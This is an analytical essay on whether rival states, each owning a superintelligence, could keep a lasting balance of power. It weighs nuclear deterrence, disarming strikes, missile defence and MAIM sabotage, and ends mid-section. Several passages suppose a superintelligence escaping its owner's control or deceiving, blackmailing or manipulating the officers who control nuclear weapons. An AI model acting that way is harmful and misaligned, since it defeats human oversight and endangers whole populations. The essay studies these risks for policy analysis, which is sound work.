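# Whether rival nations, each with its own superintelligence, could keep a lasting balance of power

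## What a balance among superintelligent states would have to do

In a balance of power among independent states, none is strong enough to impose its will on all the others. European governments maintained shifting balances for centuries. Since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the nuclear-armed states have lived under another, which rests on the threat of retaliation. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether a balance could also hold among states that each own a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons design, military planning and AI research. No superintelligence exists yet. If several governments acquire one, the balance between them might last, or it might end in a war, in one state's rule over the rest, or in machines that no government can direct.

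### States, machines and singletons

A controlled superintelligence is one that reliably does what the state that owns it directs, whether that is planning a vaccination campaign or an invasion. States would presumably use their superintelligences to design better ones, and control of one system does not guarantee control of its successor.

A multipolar order is a world in which several independent powers can each resist rule by any other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite a singleton (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005), a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent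 machine that enforced only a few background rules and left daily life almost untouched. Bostrom also counts a world whose cultures have all come to accept the same values.

Because the definition of a singleton is so broad, a balance could end by agreement as well as by conquest. If the great powers signed a treaty and built an enforcement system so strong that none could ever leave, the world would be a singleton. Each power might keep its flag and parliament, but there would be only one agency at the highest level.

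A state could end the balance by force if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take control of the world. A state with that advantage might still choose not to use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not try to rule the world with them, though it probably had too few bombs to succeed.

### How nuclear deterrence works

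Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by threatening it with harm that would outweigh anything it could gain. If State B keeps all its nuclear missiles and bombers at known places, State A can aim at those first. An attack that destroys or disables an enemy's ability to retaliate is called a disarming first strike, and if it works, A suffers little in return. So B hides some of its weapons, hardens them or keeps them moving, until A can no longer count on destroying them all. B then has a second strike, which is the ability to retaliate with forces that have survived an attack. For the threat to work, A must also believe that the surviving weapons would get through its defences and that B's leaders would use them. Once A has taken the same precautions, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, a condition called mutual assured destruction.

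Nuclear strategists widely believe that the United States and the Soviet Union both had reasonably secure second strikes by the mid-1960s, according to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards hitting the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Submarines helped most to protect the ability to retaliate, because hardly anyone thought an attacker could find and sink them all in a first strike. For a while the United States also kept some of its bombers in the air at all times, but this was expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. Hardened missile silos, in large enough numbers, could also protect their owner's ability to retaliate, but an arsenal that large would threaten the other side with a disarming first strike.

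That last difficulty is why strategists talk about stability as well as deterrence. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Christopher Chyba (2020) notes that the term has no agreed definition and takes it to include crisis stability and arms race stability. Crisis stability, at its core, means that no state would gain an advantage by attacking first during a confrontation. Chyba's broader definition also requires that a false alarm or a breakdown in command should not set off a nuclear war. Arms race stability means that states in peacetime have reasons to avoid cycles of building and counter-building, which are expensive and can produce weapons that make a first strike attractive again.

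A change in hardware can destroy crisis stability even if nobody's intentions change. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 50 silos and has nothing left, while its enemy still has 50 missiles. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Each state then has a strong reason to fire first, and knows that the other does too. Both superpowers did put several warheads on their silo-based missiles, which Chyba calls destabilising for this reason. Multiple warheads on American submarine missiles were less of a problem, because an enemy that cannot find the submarines is not tempted to attack them.

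Defences can do similar damage. An American missile shield might discourage an attack by North Korea, which has few long-range missiles. Chyba points out that China could see the same shield as a way to intercept the few missiles it had left after an American first strike.

Nuclear deterrence depends on technical facts that could have been different. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroyed other weapons over a much wider radius, and launches were very hard to detect. Neither side could then have been sure of being able to retaliate. Whoever attacked first would have escaped relatively unharmed, or at least believed so, and mutual fear could easily have started an all-out war even if both governments preferred peace. Some scholars think that avoiding nuclear war took a good deal of luck even in the real Cold War. A superintelligence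 could be very good at changing such technical facts, so the nuclear record is not enough to show that deterrence would work between superintelligent states.

### The race and the world after it

Most writing on AI and the balance of power is about the current race among states and companies to build a superintelligence. Much less is about a world in which several states already have their own, and writers often use arguments about the race in place of arguments about that world.

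Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI ability grows rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. At some point in such an explosion, the first project to build AGI (AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can) would determine what happens next for the world. The project could choose to give power back to others, for instance by releasing its models openly. According to the essay, the likelihood of one project gaining this much power depends on how fast, large and concentrated the explosion is. If it is fast and concentrated enough, the project that wins the race to AGI may prevent a balance among superintelligent states from ever forming.

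Policy plans tend to stop at the arrival of superintelligence. AI 2040, a scenario published in 2026, comes with five plans, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*: a slowdown that America and China agree on, sabotage of Chinese projects to buy time, a contest in which the leader uses up its lead, an outright race, and a complete shutdown. AI 2040 favors the slowdown, which in its story ends in 2040 with people handing over to the AIs. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI projects behind them, also deals with the race.

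Conclusions about the race to build superintelligence may not hold once the race is over. Sabotage may set a half-built project back by months or years, but a state that already has a superintelligence can use it to find the saboteur, repair the damage and plan a reply. A head start of a few weeks might be decisive if the first to finish can block everyone else, but matter little among states whose systems are all mature and improving slowly. It is disputed whether progress would ever slow in this way.

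A second confusion is about who the powers are. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay on one AI power versus many, treats the AGIs themselves as the competing actors. So does the blogger Beren (2026) in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*. Beren thinks the world might settle into a relatively stable equilibrium of many AIs that partly compete and partly cooperate, perhaps copying themselves until they reach the limits of the available energy. Such a world could be multipolar without being a balance among states, because it could contain no human government that mattered.

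The question starts from a world in which at least two states each own a superintelligence, each has working control of its own, and none has a decisive strategic advantage. It is whether there will still be several independent powers, each directing its own machines, a very long time later. This starting point is optimistic, and the world may never reach it, but assuming it separates the problems that rivalry creates from the problem of building a controllable superintelligence in the first place.

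### One ruler or many

Bostrom thinks rival superintelligent states probably could not keep a balance of power in the long run. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he calls "more likely true than not" while treating it as an open question. One argument is historical. People have moved from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to regional alliances and international institutions. If this trend continues, it would lead to a single top level of political organization. Technology could also favor a singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI would all make it easier to govern the world from one place, and a breakthrough in AI could give one actor a lead that it then used to keep everyone else from catching up. Finally, only a singleton may be able to solve some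 coordination problems, including dangerous arms races, and a catastrophe could create the political will to form one, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

Bostrom also sees forces working against a singleton. Strong cryptography could frustrate central control, and people may resist a singleton if they judge it too dangerous. They would have reason to, because a bad singleton would face none of the pressures that correct one state among many. When such a state adopts ruinous policies, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and better-run neighbours show what else is possible.

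The historical trend is the weakest part of this case. The lands of the Holy Roman Empire held some 300 nearly sovereign territories in 1648 and belong to a handful of states today, but empires have also broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 founding members to 193. Neither the UN nor the League of Nations ever had nearly enough power to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The technological argument is much stronger because it doesn't depend on a trend. It requires only one big enough lead and an owner willing to use it. Even if the singleton hypothesis is true, a balance could still be a great success, because "eventually" sets no deadline. The rival states could keep the peace for 500 years and then merge into a federation.

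Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, suspects that a single ruler seems the natural end point mainly because central solutions, such as a world government or a machine that runs everything, are easier to imagine than the many ways independent powers might coexist. Bertrand Russell's forecast around 1950 that the century would end in world government or ruin is some evidence of this bias, since it ended in neither. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes a related complaint about current work, that most plausible scenarios in which AGI comes soon lean towards one centre, either AI companies under close government direction or a single AGI that escapes control.

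In the slides and discussion of *distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo argues that centralised agents are more efficient and distributed ones more robust. An agent with one leader fails if somebody deceives or subverts that leader. Ngo admits that robustness is hard to formalise, since it means doing well in situations that nobody predicted. The claim is also about agents in general and isn't based on a model of states or weapons. One reader replied that only a single central agent is a stable equilibrium. The reader argued that an AI will stop the others from progressing as soon as it can, and that two equally capable AIs will join forces to hold back the rest.

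That reply assumes that stopping a rival is easy. It hasn't been easy among nuclear powers, which is part of the reason there are nine of them. Ngo's suspicion is a good reason to give less weight to how natural a singleton feels, but it doesn't explain what would hold a balance together.

### The conditions

A lasting balance would have to meet six conditions, and the failure of any one could be enough to end it.

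1. No state can disarm another. Each must keep some means of retaliation that would survive the best attack a superintelligence could plan, and its rivals must believe that it has one.
2. No state gets too far ahead. Leads will come and go, but each must stay short of a decisive strategic advantage. Secrecy makes this harder to judge. A country cannot develop a missile shield without tests that its rivals can see, whereas a government's advances in AI, as Chyba observes, probably stay hidden unless spies find them, and rivals who cannot see tend to assume the worst.
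3. No state gains by striking first. A state that cannot fully disarm its rival may still attack if it expects to be weaker later, or if it believes that an attack on itself is about to come.
4. No state loses control of its own superintelligence. Working control at the start has to survive every upgrade, under pressure from competitors who may be upgrading faster.
5. All of this holds among several powers at once. The Cold War was mostly a contest between two. With three, an arsenal large enough to deter two rivals together may look to either of them like preparation for attack.
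6. It goes on holding. A singleton, once formed, might be stable for ever, in Bostrom's view, if it had good enough means of surveillance and security. A balance has no such resting point and would have to come through every new weapon, every change of leadership and every crisis.

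## Whether nuclear retaliation would still deter a state with superintelligence

If a state could destroy or block every nuclear weapon its rivals own, it would have little to fear from them, and the balance of power would end. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former technology official at the White House, described three ways to do this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker could find and destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop any surviving missiles. A superintelligence might also deceive, blackmail or persuade the people who would give the order or carry it out.

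*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, lists "superweapons" that AI might make possible. With some of them, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure, an exotic electromagnetic pulse device or a new generation of drones, a state could subdue its adversaries in most disputes but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Others would threaten the ability to retaliate. New sensors might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide. AI might pinpoint every mobile missile launcher, or run a "fog of war machine" that feeds a government elaborate deceptions. A missile shield might stop a retaliatory strike. The last item on the list is "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

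Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison fits the end of the race to build superintelligence, when only one state has it. After the race, each rival would have its own superintelligence working on countermeasures.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the fullest case that nuclear retaliation would still deter a state with superintelligence. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, and he intends his argument to cover that whole range. He also intends it to hold when a nuclear-armed state without AGI faces an enemy that has it. If he is right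 about that harder case, deterrence should be easier between two states that both have superintelligence.

### Finding every weapon

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The search area is tens of millions of square miles, and because seawater blocks nearly all radar, navies depend mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it on the way. Modern submarines make very little noise, and commercial shipping is making the background louder. Winter-Levy points out that nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with each other.

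AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues. A steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and a submarine leaves faint wakes on the surface that satellite radar might pick up. Software could combine these clues with sonar, intercepted messages and reports from underwater drones to keep a running estimate of where each submarine is. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough. Most underwater drones have low endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves, and many of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam the sensors, or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That forecast may not hold if superintelligence does several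 decades of engineering in a few years.

The ocean has been partly transparent before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But to disarm the Soviet Union, the United States would have had to sink the submarines and destroy the missiles and bombers on land at the same moment.

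Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) considers whether AI could make these launchers vulnerable. Drones could watch them continuously, and algorithms could combine the images fast enough to track them almost in real time. But the attacker must then send each launcher's position to a weapon, fire it and wait for it to arrive. A truck driving at 40 miles an hour can be ten miles away after a 15-minute missile flight. Sending the missile updated positions on its way down would remove much of that protection, if they got through. Horowitz writes about AI built for particular military tasks, not superintelligence, and thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how such AI affects nuclear stability.

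Tracking submarines and trucks depends on sensor fusion, which includes working out which readings from different sensors belong to the same object. Suppose sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites each report ten contacts. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair the first two lists and about 13 trillion ways to match all three. Software can immediately reject most of these as absurd, but every extra sensor and every decoy multiplies the number.

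Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming first strike is computationally intractable. According to Fearon's account of the argument, results in theoretical computer science make it certain that AGI could not solve the problem, and even quantum computers might not help. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon look for more general limits of this kind in physics and computational complexity theory.

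Intractability results usually concern a problem's worst cases, but an attacker has to solve only the case it faces. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although nobody has a fast method that finds the best route in every case. Geist answers that the defender can keep making the case harder by adding decoys. His claim is a good reason to expect tracking to stay imperfect, but how imperfect depends on what the defender builds.

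### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Small imperfections matter because the attacker has to succeed against every weapon. Suppose it has an independent 95% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines. Its chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one escapes. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so Winter-Levy thinks a single escape would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

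| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all of 10 | Chance of destroying all of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A government that wanted to be 99% sure of destroying 100 mobile launchers would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. Destroying a single weapon also takes several steps. To sink a submarine, for example, an attacker has to detect it, follow it, deliver a weapon and have that weapon work. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the attacker will sink one submarine 96% of the time and all of a fleet of ten only 67% of the time.

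All these calculations assume that misses are independent, but real misses may have a common cause. Suppose a new detection method has a 95% chance of revealing all ten submarines and a 5% chance of revealing none. The chance of finding any given submarine is still 95%, and the average number of survivors is still half a submarine. But the chance of finding all ten rises from 60% to 95%, and in the remaining 5% of cases all ten survive.

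An attack on the command system could reduce the defender's chance of retaliating even more, because the attacker would not have to find the weapons before they could fire. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of stopping the order to fire from reaching any submarine and, independently, a 60% chance of sinking all ten. The defender can retaliate only if both efforts fail, which happens 4% of the time. A larger arsenal gives strong protection against a hunt but little against a failure that affects every weapon. If the defender had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker would almost certainly fail to destroy them all, but the attack on the command system would still have a 90% chance of working.

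### Stopping the order to fire

Fearon's main answer to hacking is to air-gap the command system, keeping it physically separate from outside networks. States already do this to a significant degree and could do it much more strictly. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are not networked and can run on 1950s technology. But air gaps can be breached. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines without an internet connection, probably on USB drives.

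For orders that have to travel by radio, Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with random codes on paper that only the sender and receiver hold. If the codes are truly random, secret and never reused, no amount of intelligence can recover the message from the signal, though an attacker could still jam it.

Jamming can only delay retaliation, because the weapons still exist. The attacker would have to destroy them, or overthrow the government that owns them, before communications came back. Defenders can also prepare to retaliate without contact with their government. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. Horowitz writes that, according to most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear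 attack and got no response from the General Staff. Historians disagree about whether it was ever fully in service. If a defender had a system like that, cutting its communications after an attack could trigger the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent.

The officers and leaders who control nuclear weapons are harder to protect than cables. Fearon considers an AGI that could quickly identify these people and then brainwash or extort them, and he admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about it. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. This is a large concession, because an attacker may not need mind control. Blackmail, forged orders and false intelligence are old techniques, and confusing a few people for a few hours might be enough to prevent retaliation.

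The usual safeguards against rogue officers could make this worse. If two officers have to agree to a launch, an enemy needs to suborn only one of them to prevent it. A state could let each of ten submarine crews retaliate without orders from above. An attacker with a 95% chance of stopping any one crew would then see its chance of stopping all ten fall to about 60%, provided that the same trick didn't work on every crew. But any one of those crews could also start a nuclear war by itself.

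### Shields, and weapons that avoid them

Good missile defence would let an attacker miss a few of its enemy's weapons and still escape serious harm. This is central to the most detailed recent case for a disarming strike, the blogger pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026). The AI in it need not be superintelligent. It automates most of the design work behind satellites, interceptors and guidance systems, which makes known technologies cheap enough to build in enormous numbers. The surprise attack comes in the mid-2030s, while most of the victim's submarines are in port and its mobile launchers are in their garrisons. Missiles fired from near the coast or from orbit arrive in under ten minutes, but the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a reply. That leaves the few submarines at sea. The attacker sinks as many as it can find and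 shoots down any missiles the rest launch.

The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If one submarine survived the attacker's first strike and fired 100 warheads, the attacker would need 12 interceptors of this quality per warhead, or 1,200 in all, for a 99% chance of stopping every one. Pimpale thinks a superpower with AI-driven manufacturing could afford far more than that, with thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. If each warhead travelled with nine indistinguishable decoys, the attacker would need 12,000. And if all the interceptors relied on the same software, a trick that fooled one might fool them all, regardless of how many there were.

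Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random in flight. A fractional orbital bombardment system, which briefly puts a warhead into orbit and then brings it down, can also vary the warhead's path. A state that expected to lose contact with its missiles could program them before launch, although that would be dangerous in other ways.

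States that feared a missile shield could also deliver nuclear weapons by other means. They could hide bombs inside the rival's territory, on the seabed or in remote orbits, or send underwater drones towards its ports. Smugglers get large amounts of drugs across guarded borders, and in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Fearon also points to Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which Russia seems to be developing partly because it worries about American missile defence. A state could even put its submarines in a lake to keep them away from foreign submarine hunters. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion of Lake Superior for the United States, Baikal for Russia and Qinghai for China.

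In pimpale's scenario, the attacker has the better AI, so it can answer each countermeasure before the defender thinks of the next one. The whole project takes two to five years once the attacker's lead is large enough. If both states had roughly equal superintelligences, the attacker would lose its advantage in speed. It would also have to put about 100,000 interceptors into orbit without alarming anyone, perhaps by disguising them as something like a data centre in space, as pimpale suggests for orbital weapons. An alarmed victim could send its launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea within days or weeks. Pimpale agrees that keeping the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than building a defence.

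### An attack without a rehearsal

A disarming strike would require sensors, missiles, software and people to carry out thousands of steps at nearly the same moment, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Air traffic control is also very complicated, but its operators see every day whether it works. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate such an attack's chance of success, since simulations rest on assumptions that only a real attack could check. In the interview, Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, and asks whether the president would accept this without question.

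A state could rehearse parts of a plan to disarm a nuclear rival. Its navy could track the rival's submarines for years and check its predictions against their movements, and it could test interceptors against its own missiles. But it could not test every part together against an enemy that was trying to survive. A president might still be inclined to trust a superintelligence's prediction that the plan would work if it had been right about everything else for ten years.

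Leaders might be too ready to believe that a first strike would succeed. Horowitz argues that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them. Such overconfidence could lead to a disastrous attack even if the defender's forces were quite safe. A government that thought it had a 99% chance of success might attack when the true figure was 60%. Fearon thinks a planned attack of this kind is unlikely because leaders would rarely find the gain worth the risk. He worries more that each side in a crisis might fear the other was about to strike.

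### Crises as auctions

If a disarming strike remains unreliable, superintelligence gives a state much less power over its nuclear-armed rivals than its economy and army would suggest. Fearon compares intense conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which are decided by size, strength and skill, and conflicts since then to auctions in which states bid by accepting risk. Conflict changed in this way because, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s, a state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Even a state that is losing badly on the battlefield can raise its bid, for example by using one nuclear weapon and threatening to use more. The side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war tends to win, so how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as its strength.

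Fearon's example is North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. North Korea can now deter an invasion on its own, because Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to use that advantage to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon concludes that a state could use AGI to vastly expand its economy and still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed adversary.

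North Korea is an imperfect test of whether nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one. It survived for more than 50 years after the Korean War before first testing a bomb in 2006, and its alliance with China and artillery within range of Seoul helped protect it. Russia, a useful second case, has an economy about a fifteenth the size of America's, according to Winter-Levy, yet there are firm limits to what the United States can force it to do on matters it cares about deeply.

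The threat of nuclear retaliation protects only what a state would plausibly risk its cities to defend. Goldstein and Salib note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to fight a nuclear war over Ukraine would not have been credible. A state with much better AI might win one proxy war after another without attacking its rivals' own territory. If the United States lost such wars, it could still defend itself but could no longer police the world. A multipolar order could survive that, though some members would have very little influence beyond their borders.

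A superintelligence might also help a state decide how much risk to take in a nuclear standoff. If it could predict fairly accurately how much risk a rival's leaders would accept, the state could accept slightly more each time. The rival could respond by making its decisions harder to predict, but that would create other dangers.

### Abilities without limits

Fearon's replies depend on superintelligence having limits. Fearon compares assuming otherwise to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If a defender air-gaps its command system, the AGI brainwashes the officers. If it smuggles bombs past a missile shield, the AGI detects every smuggler. If the attacker may have any ability that physics allows, the threats are endless and there is no protection against them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work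 everywhere, by force if necessary. Even winning the race would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such powers.

Fearon looks for limits, even loose ones, on what an AGI could do. A general who chooses among several plans by tossing a coin in private can hide the choice at least until the order goes out, because the AGI has no information about the toss. Complicated events far in the future are unpredictable for a similar reason. A brilliant weapon design is also useless until people have built the factories and trained the crews, which takes thousands of decisions by organisations with different goals. This limit would weaken if machines ran most of the factories.

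An attacker can sometimes get around the limits on prediction. One reader of the essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* commented that a sensible owner would ask an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. For example, if a general tosses a coin to choose between two routes, an attacker that can block both doesn't need to know how the coin landed.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that humans can usefully predict the limits of a superintelligence's abilities. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that it would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". They suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. The gorillas might correctly observe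 that humans are weak and climb badly without knowing that rifles exist.

This is a serious objection to Fearon's confidence, but it doesn't show that deterrence would fail. If humans can't tell what a superintelligence could do, they also can't tell whether it would be better at attack or defence. Fearon is right that assuming unlimited abilities is useless as a basis for policy, but that doesn't make such abilities less likely. His case is strongest where the obstacle to a disarming strike is missing information or the time a missile takes to arrive, because intelligence alone doesn't remove either. It is weaker where it relies on humans having thought of all the important ways to attack. There is some answer to each of the physical methods described so far, but it would be overconfident to put the chance of a successful disarming strike near zero.

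### When the defender has a superintelligence too

A state with its own superintelligence would be much harder to disarm than one without. It could use the superintelligence to find flaws in its command system, design quieter submarines and better decoys, and work out which new sensors a rival might be building. Sensors can also help the defender. Winter-Levy notes that Russia and China could use underwater sensor networks to protect their submarines, which usually stay fairly close to home. The attacker would still have to find nearly all of the defender's weapons, because a few surviving ones would be enough to retaliate. If the two superintelligences are about equally capable, this favours the defender's ability to retaliate.

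Fearon guesses that conventional war would also shift in favour of defence once several states had AGI. An invading army has to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting would make it easier to find and hit. If each side had hacked the other, neither could be sure its own systems would work when needed, so complicated attacks would be less tempting.

States with equally capable superintelligences could still have unequal nuclear forces. A state may know exactly how to build a submarine that the new sensors can't detect and still need years to build ten of them. The danger of such a delay depends on how far ahead the other side is and how fast it can build. A superintelligence could also be a weak point for its owner. If the same system guarded the communications, placed the decoys and checked the launch orders, an enemy that corrupted it could defeat all three protections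 at once. A state might be wise to keep some retaliatory forces simple and entirely separate from that system.

Some of the other protections would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state which feared an AI-enabled attack might give more people the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody keeps sending a signal to stop it. A weaker state might even hide a large stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, hoping that fear of a nuclear winter would deter an attack. No missile shield could stop the explosion. An automatic system might have nobody to recognise a false alarm, as the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a warning system reported an American attack that did not exist.

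Horowitz argues that states are less likely to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they are confident that those forces would survive an attack. Superintelligence could therefore increase the danger of war long before it could disarm any state, by making governments doubt that their forces would survive. Those governments might have time only to automate nuclear launch, unless they noticed the problem early enough to send more submarines to sea and build more decoys.

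## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Nuclear weapons can deter an attack, but they are poorly suited to stopping a rival from quietly building a better AI, because few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over it. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM to deter rivals from doing this during the race to build superintelligence. If it worked, no state could reach superintelligence alone, so it might also lead to a world in which several states have one.

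### Watching, warning and sabotage

The argument for this kind of deterrence is that a government has a strong reason to stop a rival that is approaching superintelligence. The rival could use the system to develop superweapons and dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the system, which might then threaten every country. The government has to act early, because a finished superintelligence might be able to block the sabotage.

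So states watch one another. They can count advanced chips, look for large data centres and follow what leading scientists are working on. They should worry most about what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next generation of AI. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion and turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people. Their example of a red line is a huge fleet of AIs engineering their successors with full autonomy.

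A state that finds such a project escalates in steps. It starts with espionage, then uses covert sabotage to slow the work. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

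Under the proposal, states should leave their own AI projects open to sabotage. Burying data centres under a mountain would make them safer from attack, but rivals might see the digging as the start of a bid for dominance and attack before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues advise building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and allowing inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from one that runs a chatbot. Governments would also keep discussing which projects they would not tolerate.

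### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the attack | A nuclear attack by the enemy | A rival's AI project that seems close to dominance |
| When it comes | After the enemy has struck | Before the project is finished |
| What it destroys | Cities and armed forces | The project, at least at first |
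| What has to stay safe | Forces that can retaliate | The ability to spy and to sabotage |
| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years |

Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In strategists' stricter usage it is closer to prevention, because the rival is growing stronger but may not be about to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They therefore dismiss the criticism that MAIM lacks a secure second strike, arguing that it never relied on one.

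*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model of the race to AGI (2025), shows why a second strike matters so much in the nuclear case. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I* to launch and has a probability π of disarming the enemy. Success wins a prize worth *V*, and failure brings retaliation that costs *D*. The attacker breaks even when

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

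If *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, an attacker with a 90% chance of success needs a prize worth about 122. With a 10% chance, it needs one worth 9,100. A secure second strike pushes π towards zero, so attacking is almost never worthwhile and waiting is safe. Waiting is dangerous in the model's AI race because the first state to finish dominates the others completely and they cannot retaliate. That assumption is much too strong if Fearon is right that nuclear retaliation would remain possible after superintelligence. Even so, a government that accepted the assumption would be under great pressure to stop its rival from finishing first.

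### Three claims

The policy researcher Oscar Delaney reduces the argument to three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. In his version, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar. Delaney gives this a 70% chance.
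2. If so, China sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months. Delaney puts this at 60%.
3. If China does that, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. This also gets 60%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they show how quickly an argument becomes less likely to hold as steps are added. Even if each claim were 80% likely, the product would be only 51%. The argument also requires that the United States never build superintelligence alone, and a six-month delay is much less than that.

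The first claim depends on the size of the gap between the rivals' AIs. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, China has little to fear and no reason to attack. Russia might have more reason to attack, because it has less hope than China of catching up by other means.

### Seeing a rival's progress

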